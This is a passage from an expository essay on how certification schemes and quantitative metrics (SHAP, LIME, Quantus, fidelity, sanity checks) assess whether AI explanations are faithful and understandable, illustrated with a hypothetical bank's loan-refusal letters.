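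The matrix therefore records expert opinion in 2022, which supports two opposite policies. A certifier could certify the procedures, which it knew how to audit, or decline to certify explainability until better tests existed. Most chose the first option. TÜV Austria already had a catalogue for certifying low-risk applications of supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples.

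### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Of the certificates now available, the one for ISO/IEC 42001 has the least to do with the explanations themselves. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) point out in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* that it is not a technical specification for individual systems.

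To get the certificate, the bank would decide which of its activities the management system covers. It would then assess the risks and the effects on people, assign responsibilities, train staff, run internal audits and have senior managers review the results. One annex to the standard lists controls, including some on information for users. The bank would record which controls it applies and why it leaves out the others. Another annex names transparency and explainability among the objectives an organisation might adopt.

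For the loan letters, an auditor might find a policy that every refused applicant receives reasons, a manager responsible for that policy and a log of complaints. If the SHAP software broke in April, the manager and the log would make the bank more likely to notice. But the standard does not prescribe a test of the letters' fidelity or set a minimum share of applicants who must understand them. The auditor might pick the loan model as an example of the bank's work, but would still be judging whether the bank followed its own procedures.

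Some newer awards have a similar form. The *Trustworthy AI Assessment Guideline* (2026) sets out the conditions for a seal of quality from Know Center, an Austrian research centre. It describes applicants as opting for a quality management system, and its principles include explainability, economic viability and "digital humanism". A loan applicant who saw such a seal on the bank's website could not infer that anyone had checked her letter.

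### The scheme from Zurich and CertX

*AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes how researchers at Zurich University of Applied Sciences worked with CertX, a Swiss certification company, to connect requirements of this kind to technical methods. The team analysed 38 documents, including EU legislation, ISO/IEC and IEEE standards, EASA's guidance and the Fraunhofer catalogue, and used them to derive objectives that an applicant should achieve. Each objective has one or more means of compliance, which are accepted ways to show that the applicant has met it. Some are processes, some are documents and others are technical methods that the applicant must apply.

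The scheme has 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance. Transparency, which includes explainability, accounts for 29 of the objectives and 53 of the means of compliance. An earlier version had the same number of transparency objectives but 100 means of compliance, and Forster and colleagues do not explain the drop.

They print the explainability objective in full. The applicant should "identify and document the methods" that satisfy the explainability needs it has specified, for the model, its outputs or both. The wording closely follows EASA's guidance. There are four means of compliance:

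- Document the explanation methods, with a type and scope of explanation that suit the stakeholders.
- State the rules that apply to the current decision. For a decision tree, this means listing the branches that led to the output.
- For a linear regression, name the inputs that mattered most to the decision.
- For "white-box models", use interpretability methods, either general ones or ones made for that type of model.

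The last item is puzzling because people can already read white-box models. The matching passage in the Fraunhofer catalogue is about black-box models, so this is probably a slip. None of the four items requires evidence that an explanation is accurate. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Forster and colleagues want explanation methods to be evaluated both statistically and by human reviewers, so the full scheme requires more than this objective does.

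The applicant first classifies its system as minimal, limited or high risk, and the certifier verifies the classification, which determines how rigorous the evaluation will be. The applicant then applies the metrics and methods and supplies evidence for each means of compliance. The certifier assesses the system against the same list and can run the technical methods itself. At the bank, CertX could recompute the SHAP values for someone the bank refused, without relying on the bank's file.

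Two pieces of software support the work. The team put the scheme into Jira, a project-management program, as a set of linked records with the means of compliance listed under each objective. CertX can copy and adapt these records for a new customer. The second is a pipeline that stores each version of a model's code, parameters and data. When someone changes the code or the data, the pipeline retrains the model and reruns the tests. Developers can use it to track their own compliance, and certifiers can use it to test a client's model. For the bank, it would record which model version produced which reasons. The pipeline makes the tests repeatable, but someone still has to choose tests that would expose a bad explanation.

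Forster and colleagues tried the workflow on two computer-vision systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. They write that these trials demonstrate the scheme's effectiveness, but they give no results. They do not report how many objectives either system met, which ones it failed, whether CertX issued a certificate or whether two assessors would have agreed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the scheme separates good explanations from bad ones.

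### A worked example with skin lesions

Denzel, Brunner and colleagues describe the same scheme in more detail in *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*. They work through a few objectives for a neural network they trained on a public collection of 25,331 skin images. To keep their industrial partners anonymous, they chose an illustrative example unrelated to the partners' test cases.

They cover three transparency objectives. For the first, they name physicians and the developer as the stakeholders, but not patients, because the application may need to be explainable only to domain experts. They then decide that both groups need explanations of single diagnoses and that the developer also needs an explanation of the whole model. They choose two methods. SHAP shows which parts of an image counted for or against a diagnosis, and activation maps show what kind of image makes the network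 respond most strongly.

The evidence consists of pictures. Denzel and colleagues observe that the values in the SHAP map for one melanoma "seem to support" the signs doctors look for, such as an asymmetric shape and irregular colour. This is evidence of coherence, in Nauta and colleagues' sense, but not of fidelity. The activation maps are somewhat better evidence of fidelity, because the map for a properly trained network differs visibly from the map for a badly configured one, so the method responds to the model. Denzel and colleagues report no fidelity score for either method.

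Denzel and colleagues treat reliability differently from interpretability. They add noise and brightness changes to the test images, run 1,000 simulations for each image at each level, and report the accuracy and the calibration error, which measures how far the network's confidence departs from its accuracy. Accuracy is about 71 per cent with mild noise and about 68 per cent with the strongest combination of disturbances. A certifier could compare these figures, but not a picture, with a target. They acknowledge that research on metrics for explanations is still lacking, so interpretability lagged behind reliability, as it had in the 2022 matrix.

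### How Fraunhofer's catalogue assesses explainability

The Fraunhofer catalogue requires more testing. Transparency is one of its six dimensions. The developer first rates the need for transparency as low, medium or high. If the need is low, the assessment of that dimension ends. The rating must be high if a lack of transparency would break the law, so a bank that must by law give applicants reasons for its decisions would have to complete the rest of the transparency assessment.

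The chapter then covers explanations for users and affected persons, transparency for experts, records for later audits, and how to maintain these while the system is in use. In each area, the developer analyses the risks, sets objectives, defines criteria and takes measures. The developer must also argue in writing that the measures meet the criteria.

There are eight measures for users and affected persons. Five require only documentation, for example of why the developer did not use an interpretable model. The other three require tests:

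- A statistical test must show that the explanations have the properties the developer promised. It should consider fidelity, especially in cases where the model makes mistakes.
- A test of clarity must show that the intended readers understand the explanations. The developer can run a study for this, with participants whose qualifications roughly match those of the real audience.
- The developer must try out its process for answering people's questions before relying on it.

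For experts, the catalogue adds a sanity check that tests whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In its example, the developer retrains an image classifier on randomly shuffled labels, so that it learns nonsense, and compares its heatmaps with those of the original model. If they look much the same, they have the same fault as the edge-like heatmaps that Nauta and colleagues describe. The bank could do the same by shuffling its records of who defaulted and retraining the scoring model. If the letters still gave debt as the reason in the same cases, they would not be describing the model.

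These tests are a serious answer to the charge of box-ticking, but the developer keeps much discretion over them. It chooses its own criteria but must be able to justify them. A "significant proportion" of test readers must find the explanations clear, but the catalogue gives no figure. If the system fails a criterion, the developer documents the deviation and later judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

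The example for the statistical test, checking whether a heat map highlights the parts of an image that people consider relevant, is also weak. As with the melanoma, this tests whether the explanation is plausible. If a model relied on the wrong part of the image, an accurate heat map would look implausible to people.

### A self-certification in January 2026

Autischer and colleagues applied the catalogue to software that recognises emotions in faces. An art installation uses the software to adapt the plot of a film to the viewer's expression. The original program was no longer in development, so they rebuilt it. They then assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. They had time to examine only reliability and fairness, although other dimensions also carried a medium risk. Their study therefore provides no evidence about how well the transparency chapter works, but it does show what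 testing can add to documentation.

The documents for the first version reported an accuracy of about 54 per cent across four emotions. Tests then showed that the model's average confidence in its answers was only about 27 per cent, when an even split between four emotions would give 25. Its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four options. The model was often right but could hardly distinguish its best answer from the others, which the accuracy figures could not show.

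The improved version reached 68 per cent accuracy, above the 60 per cent target, and an average confidence of 79 per cent. Autischer and colleagues count the higher confidence as a success, but it now exceeds the accuracy by more than ten points, which suggests that the model is overconfident. A calibration test like the one for the skin-lesion network would have checked for this.

The fairness assessment involved discretion. Accuracy was above 68 per cent for people under 70 but only 46 per cent for older people. The team could not find more training data for older people and noted that they are not the installation's main audience. It recorded the gap as a known limitation and concluded that the system satisfied the fairness requirements. That may be reasonable for an art installation, and the team says that other uses would require a solution first. But the result is a declaration rather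 than a certificate, because the people who built the system also decided which failures mattered.

### AI Verify and aviation

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, launched AI Verify in 2022 and made its software open source the following year. A company uses it to assess its own system against 11 principles, including explainability. For some principles, the company only answers questions about its procedures and points to documents as evidence. For explainability, it also runs software that uses methods such as SHAP to calculate how much each input contributed to the model's predictions. The result is a report without a pass mark or a certificate.

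The calculation is useful, but it produces an explanation and does not test one. If the bank ran it on the loan model, postcode might appear at the top of the chart. Someone would still have to compare the chart with the letters to notice that the letters do not mention postcode.

EASA's guidance is more specific about audiences. Its Concept Paper Issue 02 of March 2024 separates the explanations that pilots and other end users need during operations from those that engineers, authorities and accident investigators need during development or after an event. For the second group, the applicant should list the people concerned, describe what they need and document methods that provide it. For end users, the applicant should decide how detailed each explanation will be and when it will appear, since a pilot may have only seconds to read it. The applicant should also make sure that explanations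 are clear and valid. The validity requirement goes beyond the explainability objective that CertX adapted, although EASA sets no common numerical threshold for it.

In November 2025 EASA began to turn its guidance into rules by publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the EU's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the framework covers explainability, and its requirements depend on how much authority the AI has and how much it affects safety. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

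In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human end user may be somewhere else or not involved at all. Explanations for investigators then matter more, because there may be nobody to read an explanation during the operation. In September 2026 the agency still described both the rules and Issue 03 as proposals, so there is no record yet of how applicants fare under them.

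### Complete records and a useless explanation

The main objection to certifying the process is that a developer can do all the paperwork and still give people a useless explanation. Defenders reply that their schemes also require technical tests. Evaluating this reply requires considering a bank that both keeps good records and runs those tests.

Suppose the average risk in the reference group is 6 per cent and the applicant's is 18 per cent. SHAP attributes 8 of the 12 extra percentage points to her postcode, 3 to missed payments and 1 to debt. A manager removes postcode from all letters because applicants cannot easily move house. Her letter then gives the next two inputs, missed payments and debt, as the main reasons. The file records that the audience is refused applicants, why the bank preferred SHAP to LIME, and the manager's decision with his reason.

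The bank now runs three tests from the Fraunhofer catalogue. The first is for fidelity, which the catalogue defines as the smallest possible gap between the prediction an explanation suggests and the model's actual prediction. The SHAP numbers give 6 + 8 + 3 + 1 = 18, so the gap is zero, as it always is with SHAP. For the sanity check, the bank retrains the model on shuffled records. The SHAP numbers and the letters both change, so the bank passes. Finally, it asks test readers whether the letter is clear, and most say yes.

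The bank has passed three real tests with a letter that omits the main reason. The fidelity test covered only the SHAP numbers, not the letter. The sanity check showed that the letter depends on the model, but not that it names the right inputs. The readers could judge how clear the letter was, but could not tell what was missing.

A careful assessor might still fail the bank. Two of the catalogue's optional criteria are that an explanation should accurately reflect the application and that it should identify the crucial inputs. If the bank had adopted these and applied them to the letters, it would have failed. The catalogue also requires documentation that the surrounding system, here the letter template, does not impair transparency, but it requires a test only if there is a justified suspicion that it does. The result depends on which criteria the bank picks and how suspicious the assessor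 is.

| Scheme | Test of explanations | Who sets the pass mark | Would it stop the bank's letters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None prescribed | The bank, if anyone | Only if the bank's own procedures include a comparison with the model |
| CertX, described by Forster and colleagues | Statistical and human evaluation | The applicant proposes criteria and the certifier assesses the evidence | Only if the criteria cover the letters' fidelity |
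| Fraunhofer's catalogue | Statistical test, test of clarity, sanity check | The developer, with a written justification | Only if someone applies the right criteria to the letters |
| AI Verify | Software that calculates input contributions | Nobody | Only if someone compares the results with the letters |
| EASA's guidance | The applicant makes sure that explanations are valid | No common threshold | It covers aviation, but a similar rule for banks could |

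The schemes' reply therefore only partly succeeds. Tests do find faults that are not apparent from documents, as happened with the emotion-recognition software. But requiring a test gives little protection if the applicant chooses the test, what to apply it to and the result that counts as a pass.

EASA's approach to software tools suggests a remedy. EASA wants a tool to go through qualification, a formal check that it is fit for its intended use, when people rely on its output in a safety-related activity and nobody verifies that output independently. The bank relies on the SHAP software and the letter template in the same way. A certifier could therefore insist on testing the whole chain from the score to the finished letter. It would draw the sample itself, fix the fidelity test and the threshold in advance, and refuse to accept a documented deviation in place of a pass.

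The process audit would still be worth doing. An auditor with only the letters and the model could establish that postcode was missing, but not why. The file shows that a manager deliberately removed it, so the bank can correct every letter by changing one rule. Records can also reveal that the bank forgot some applicants, such as those who do not read English well, which testing a sample of letters on fluent readers would miss.

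Defenders of the process view could object that a fixed test brings back the common score they wanted to avoid. The objection is sound for a certificate that covers lending, skin lesion diagnosis and cockpit systems, but much weaker for one that covers only loan refusals, because refused applicants mostly want to know the same few things. A certifier could set one fidelity test for all lenders and still let each choose its own model, explanation method and wording.

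## The view that auditors should measure the explanations

A certifier who fixes one fidelity test for all lenders has already moved towards the view that auditors should measure the explanations. The strongest argument for this view is that whether a letter describes the model depends only on the letter and the model. The bank's files show who approved the template, and applicants can say whether they understood the letter. But someone has to change the postcode and rerun the model to find out whether postcode mattered more than the reasons in the letter.

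Numbers also let two auditors compare results. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Quantus*, point out that people are questionable judges of whether an explanation is correct, and call for more quantitative and standardised evaluation. Two auditors who find a letter sensible may both be responding to its plausibility. If they run the same test on the same letters with the same settings, they should get nearly the same number, which they can compare with last year's or another bank's.

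### What the measures calculate

One group of measures checks whether a simple local model, such as LIME's formula g, agrees with the bank's model f. The auditor makes N slightly altered copies of the application, turns the scores from g and f into decisions, and counts the matches:

local agreement = (copies on which g and f give the same decision) / N

Other measures remove the inputs that the explanation names and record how far the score moves. If R is the set of named inputs and x is the application, then

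comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning the score falls a lot when the named inputs are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning those inputs alone nearly reproduce the score. For the bank, removing an input can mean resetting it to the reference group's values.

These two measures reveal the fault the process audit missed. SHAP attributed 8 points of the applicant's extra risk to postcode, 3 to missed payments and 1 to debt, but the letter named only missed payments and debt. Suppose resetting those two lowers her estimated risk from 18 to 13 per cent, and keeping only those two gives 9 per cent. The letter's comprehensiveness is then 5 points and its sufficiency is 9. A letter naming postcode and missed payments might score 11 for comprehensiveness and 1 for sufficiency.

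A third measure, infidelity, also takes account of the size of each number in the explanation:

infidelity = average over I of ( φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

Here I is a change to the inputs and φ is the list of numbers in the explanation. The product φ·I is the fall in the score that the explanation implies, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better. Suppose the auditor tests two changes, counting a full reset of an input as 1. Resetting postcode lowers the risk by 9 points where SHAP implies 8, and resetting the other two inputs together lowers it by 5 where SHAP implies 4. SHAP's infidelity is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. If the letter's omission of postcode counts as a zero, the letter's infidelity is (81 + 1) / 2 = 41.

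Robustness measures compare explanations of nearly identical inputs. A common one is

max-sensitivity = the largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ for any y within distance r of x

where the double bars measure the distance between two lists of numbers. Software cannot try every y, so it tries a sample. Hedström and colleagues define robustness on the assumption that the model's output stays about the same. This condition matters, because if a small rise in income sharply changes the score, the reasons should probably change too.

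Randomisation measures include the Fraunhofer catalogue's sanity check with shuffled records. In another version, the auditor replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones, explains the same case again and compares the two lists. Auditors often use Spearman's rank correlation for this, which is 1 when the lists have the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A correlation near 1 is a bad result because the explanation stayed almost the same after the auditor removed everything the model had learned.

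### What Quantus automates

Auditors can run these tests with Quantus, an open-source Python toolkit built by Hedström and colleagues, instead of programming them themselves. It contains more than 30 metrics in six categories. Three categories cover faithfulness, robustness and randomisation. The others check whether the highlighted evidence falls in a marked region, how few inputs the explanation uses, and whether it has certain mathematical properties. Once the user supplies the model, a batch of inputs and outputs, and the explanations, one line of code returns the scores.

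The auditor still has to choose the metrics, their settings and the pass mark. Hedström and colleagues warn that results can be highly sensitive to the settings, so they added warnings and checks to the software. In one demonstration, they vary only how a faithfulness test fills in the pixels it removes from an image, to see how this affects the ranking of explanation methods. For the bank, the corresponding choice is which postcode to substitute for the applicant's own.

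### How the settings change the verdict on a letter

Suppose the auditor makes 500 altered copies of the application, and LIME's formula matches the model's output on 460 of them, or 92 per cent. The explanation passes if the pass mark is 90 per cent but fails if it is 95 per cent. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 89 and 94 per cent, although the auditor can narrow that range by making more copies.

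The 92 per cent also needs to be compared with a baseline. If the model refuses 450 of the 500 copies, a formula that refused every copy would agree with it 90 per cent of the time. LIME's formula would then agree with the model on only 10 more copies than a formula that explains nothing.

The neighbourhood matters just as much. If the altered copies stay very close to the application, the model may refuse all 500, and any formula that also refuses them all scores 100 per cent. If the copies cover much larger differences in income and debt, agreement might drop to 410 out of 500, or 82 per cent. The letter and the model are the same in all three tests. If a criterion requires "90 per cent local agreement" without defining "local", whoever picks the copies can determine the result.

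To measure robustness, the auditor can compare the top three reasons before and after adding a little noise to the inputs. Here the noise changes them from postcode, missed payments and debt to postcode, missed payments and income, so the overlap is 2/3, or 67 per cent. Suppose the auditor tries 20 noisy copies, and the top three stay the same in 12 and lose one reason in 8. The average overlap is (12 + 8 × 2/3) / 20, or about 87 per cent. This passes a rule that requires an average of 80 per cent, but fails a rule that requires the same three reasons in 90 per cent of copies, because only 60 per cent of the copies kept all three. If the letter gave only one reason, postcode, it would pass both rules.

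### The Trust Score from Madagascar

An auditing protocol from a team at the University of Fianarantsoa in Madagascar combines such measures into a single score. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* tests the protocol on 253 records with 83 inputs, such as rainfall, rice production and market prices. The team trained three classifiers (a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network) to predict one of four levels of chronic malnutrition from these inputs, and explained the predictions with SHAP and LIME.

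The protocol calculates

R = 1 − average divergence between the explanation of x and those of 10 noisy copies of x

F = average over k of ( 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k inputs)| / |f(x)| )

Trust Score = 0.5 × R + 0.5 × F

R is robustness. The divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard statistic that is 0 when two explanations divide importance among the inputs in the same way. F is meant to be fidelity, with k set to 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82. The weights are equal, but an auditor can change them.

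All three classifiers scored above 0.99 out of 1 at separating the malnutrition levels, but SHAP gave every input an importance of zero for some XGBoost predictions. The original models' Trust Scores ranged from 0.640, for XGBoost with LIME, to 0.850, for the random forest with SHAP. When the team retrained the classifiers with restrictions against overfitting, all six Trust Scores rose.

The formula for F seriously contradicts the text. According to the text, an F near 1 means that removing the top inputs shifts the prediction noticeably, but under the formula it means that removing them changes almost nothing. The published results follow the formula, since F falls as more inputs are removed. For the neural network, removing LIME's top three inputs gave an F of 0.984, which the team took as a sign that those inputs were important. By the formula, the prediction moved by only 1.6 per cent.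 Removing SHAP's top three moved it by 16 per cent, yet LIME got the better Trust Score, 0.812 against 0.729. If F measured the size of the change, as the text describes, SHAP would have the higher score, about 0.47 against 0.43.

The robustness score has a related weakness. To avoid dividing by zero, the protocol adds a tiny number to every importance value, so an explanation consisting entirely of zeros becomes one in which all inputs matter equally. Two such explanations are identical, so the protocol counts them as perfectly stable. XGBoost with SHAP had the best robustness score, 0.978, but a reader cannot tell from its Trust Score of 0.799 that some of its explanations were empty.

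This small dataset can support the claim that an accurate model may come with useless explanations, because one clear case is enough, but it cannot show that SHAP is generally better than LIME. The audit covered 30 test cases, and one of the four malnutrition levels had only three records in the whole dataset. The records also come from only 23 regions over 13 years, so some test cases probably resemble the training data closely. The team acknowledges that its figures may not apply to other fields.

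### When explanation methods disagree

The flaw in F is easy to correct. Even with that fixed, auditors usually have no independently known correct explanation to compare with a letter, whereas an auditor checking a bank's accounts can often find the true balance. They might hope to manage without one by running several explanation methods and trusting what they agree on.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, tested how often explanation methods agree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order, and the direction in which each pushed the prediction. They mostly ignored the raw numbers, since LIME and SHAP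 use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement, including the top-three overlap used above.

They then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One dataset concerned criminal defendants and had only seven inputs. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases, meaning that inputs ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, which had 20 inputs. It was stronger still on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. Results were mixed for photographs. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when they scored whole regions of an image, but two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

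In a separate online study, 25 participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. The paper's best-known figure, that 86 per cent of practitioners use arbitrary rules of thumb or have no way to resolve disagreements, comes from the 14 participants who had encountered the problem at work. Of these, seven had personal rules, five had no method and two used a measure such as fidelity.

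Disagreement does not prove that any of the explanations is wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that disagreement tells us about the model only if the methods make the same assumptions, such as what it means for an input to be absent. Otherwise the methods measure different things. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found that an input can matter against one baseline and be irrelevant against another. Changing the bank's reference group can change the reasons in the same way, and both sets of reasons can be correct.

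Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are accurate either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that explanation methods agree about it more, and to adjust how much they agree. A bank could use this technique to make its SHAP and LIME results match. The match would then mainly reflect how the bank trained its model, so it would give a certifier little evidence of fidelity.

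### What randomisation tests can rule out

Tests can show that some explanations fail even when there is no correct answer to compare them with. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a neural network's prediction. They replaced the network's parameters with random values one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the new maps with the originals. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training data, and again compared the maps.

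Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was randomised, so those maps could not have described what the network had learned.

Other results depended on how similarity was measured. After randomisation, the maps from a method called integrated gradients still showed the outline of the bird in the original picture, and the ranking of pixels by size of effect stayed similar. When the comparison included the sign of each pixel's effect, meaning whether it counted for or against the prediction, the correlation dropped to about zero. An auditor could therefore pass or fail the method depending on whether the comparison includes the sign. The sign should count for the loan letters, because an applicant needs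 to know whether an input helped or hurt her.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) gave reason to doubt even the clear failures. It used images containing two objects and trained one network to name the first object and another to name the second. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each network used, and its maps differed from those of a random network. The method's earlier failure may therefore have come partly from the task, because a single object filled the picture and left little else to highlight.

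Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient. The bank's altered letters, for example, passed a shuffled-label test even though they omitted the main reason.

### When the measures disagree

Measures of fidelity might still show which explanation is better, if they agreed with each other. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) and feature ablation, which resets one input at a time and records how the model's output changes. They used Quantus to score the explanations on 32 datasets made up of rows and columns, like the bank's records. The averages below are for models that scored between 90 and 95 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, and they include only cases that all the models predicted correctly.

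| Measure | Better if | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | Higher | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Selectivity, another faithfulness measure | Lower | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Average sensitivity to small input changes | Lower | 0.18 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

Feature ablation scores far better than the other methods on the first measure, but Pereira and colleagues suspect that this is because the measure, like feature ablation, works by changing inputs and recording the effect on the prediction. The three methods are almost level on selectivity. LIME is the most stable but the least faithful by the first measure, so its explanations may be consistently poor. Pereira and colleagues attribute some of LIME's weakness to its narrow neighbourhood, whose width they had set to 0.1.

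The results also seem to contradict those from Madagascar, where SHAP was more stable than LIME on the two tree-based models. This is probably because the Madagascar team used TreeSHAP on those models, which calculates its numbers exactly, whereas Kernel SHAP estimated them from 200 samples. When the team used Kernel SHAP on the neural network, LIME was slightly more stable. If a criterion lists only "SHAP", the auditor therefore can't tell which version to test.

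In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They illustrate why with the example of a refused borrower. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to her risk score only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, for a total of 9.5.

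Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two letters differently, even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose the first letter names late payments and enquiries, and the second names late payments and a short credit history. Removing the first pair lowers the score by 5.5 points, while removing the second lowers it by 7, because heavy credit use has no effect without the short history. The second letter therefore rates higher on comprehensiveness. But keeping only the first pair preserves 5.5 points of the score, while keeping only the second preserves 3, so the first letter rates higher on sufficiency.

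For Shanklin and colleagues, this shows that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A list of reasons could mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, and the auditor has to decide which claim the letter makes before testing it. The purpose of a refusal letter is to explain why someone did not qualify, so they favour comparing the applicant with others close to the approval line. That purpose does not settle everything, however. SHAP splits the joint effect of 4 equally, giving 2 to each input, so a two-reason letter based on it names late payments and enquiries. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the applicant has no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help her more than correcting either input the letter names.

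Other recent work also supports this view. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two measures of faithfulness for language models' written explanations gave different results on about 48 per cent of cases in one dataset. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's numbers with the effects of directly changing 116 internal features of a language model. With a simple linear classifier, the correlation was 0.26 for the size of the effects but close to zero for their direction. That setting is very different from a loan model, but the result is a reason to test direction separately, because a letter that gives the wrong direction could lead an applicant to make her position worse.

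Pass marks may not carry over from one dataset to another, either. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested explanations across sets of models that predict about equally well. The explanations failed its faithfulness test 6 per cent of the time on Californian house prices, but 20 to 26 per cent of the time on wine quality, where the 11 chemical inputs are correlated. Random explanations failed far more often on both datasets, so the test did separate real explanations from random ones. The inputs to a bank's model are correlated too, since people with higher incomes can usually borrow more.

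Correlated inputs also make deletion tests less reliable, because resetting one of them may create an implausible applicant, such as someone with an average income and ten times the average debt. The model's score for such a person may reflect how strange the case is more than how important the input is. Sarpong and Commey describe one remedy, which is to remove the supposedly important inputs from all the data, retrain the model and see whether its accuracy falls further than after removing random inputs. They consider this one of the more defensible tests, though it requires a lot of computation. Another drawback for the loan letters is that the retrained model is not the one that refused the applicant.

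### Calibrating the measures on models with known reasoning

Supporters of measurement can reply that correct explanations are available if researchers build the model by hand. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) hand-built small neural networks that each perform one kind of reasoning. In one network, the weight of an input depends on another input, as salary might count differently towards a credit score for younger and older customers. Because they set the weights themselves, they know the right answer for most of these networks and can calculate how far each explanation is from it. The benchmark also includes trained networks for comparison, but Lee and colleagues trust the answers only for the hand-built ones, because a trained network may not reason in the way its data suggest. Their tests also found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an explanation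 method.

A certifier could use such models to calibrate its measures before auditing anyone. It would build a loan model in which postcode adds a known amount to the risk, then write 100 accurate letters and 100 that omit the main reason. If a deletion test flags 97 of the bad letters and 4 of the good ones, the certifier can use it and knows roughly how often it errs. If another measure flags 60 of the bad letters and 40 of the good ones, the certifier should drop it, even if it is well established. The same trial can help the certifier choose the neighbourhood, the replacement values and the pass mark, so that they no longer depend on what suits the bank.

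One difficulty with this reply is that even a hand-built model needs a definition of a correct explanation. Several benchmarks include suppressor variables, which have no relation to the outcome on their own but help the model interpret another input. Suppose every applicant's recorded debt rises towards the end of the month, before the applicant pays it. The day of the month doesn't predict who will default, but the model can use it to correct the debt figure. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that most of the methods it studies give importance to such an input. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a website that scores explanation methods on problems with known answers, cites evidence that some methods do worse than simple edge detection.

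These benchmarks treat highlighting a suppressor as a mistake, because people assume that a highlighted input is related to the outcome. But the model does use the day of the month, so it belongs in a rationale under the ISO/IEC definition. A fidelity test calibrated on these benchmarks would penalise a letter for accurately reporting what the model did. The certifier therefore has to write an answer key that fits the purpose of the letters. For refused applicants, that means treating any input that affected the score as a correct answer.

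The other difficulty is that the bank's model is larger than any hand-built one and may behave in ways that nobody thought to include. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field. For lenders, that would mean the usual 20 or so inputs, with realistic correlations between them and faults copied from real letters. A measure that cannot find a missing postcode in this simulation is unlikely to find one at the bank. Even if it passes this test, it may miss faults that the simulation did not contain, so the certifier should add each new kind of fault that audits or complaints reveal and repeat the calibration.

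## The view that auditors should test human understanding

A calibrated measure can show that the applicant's letter names postcode, but not that she understands the letter. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction therefore want auditors to test whether readers understand explanations. The definition of explainability supports this view because it refers to what an audience comprehends. Leue and colleagues compared four earlier definitions of an explanation, and all four require it to have some effect on the person who receives it. By these definitions, an accurate letter that no applicant can use is not an explanation, so it should fail the audit.

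Auditors could test fidelity instead of understanding if accurate explanations reliably produced understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do with 200 online participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed each person curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes by whether each had a peak or a valley at a particular spot. A heat map was supposed to mark the spot. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

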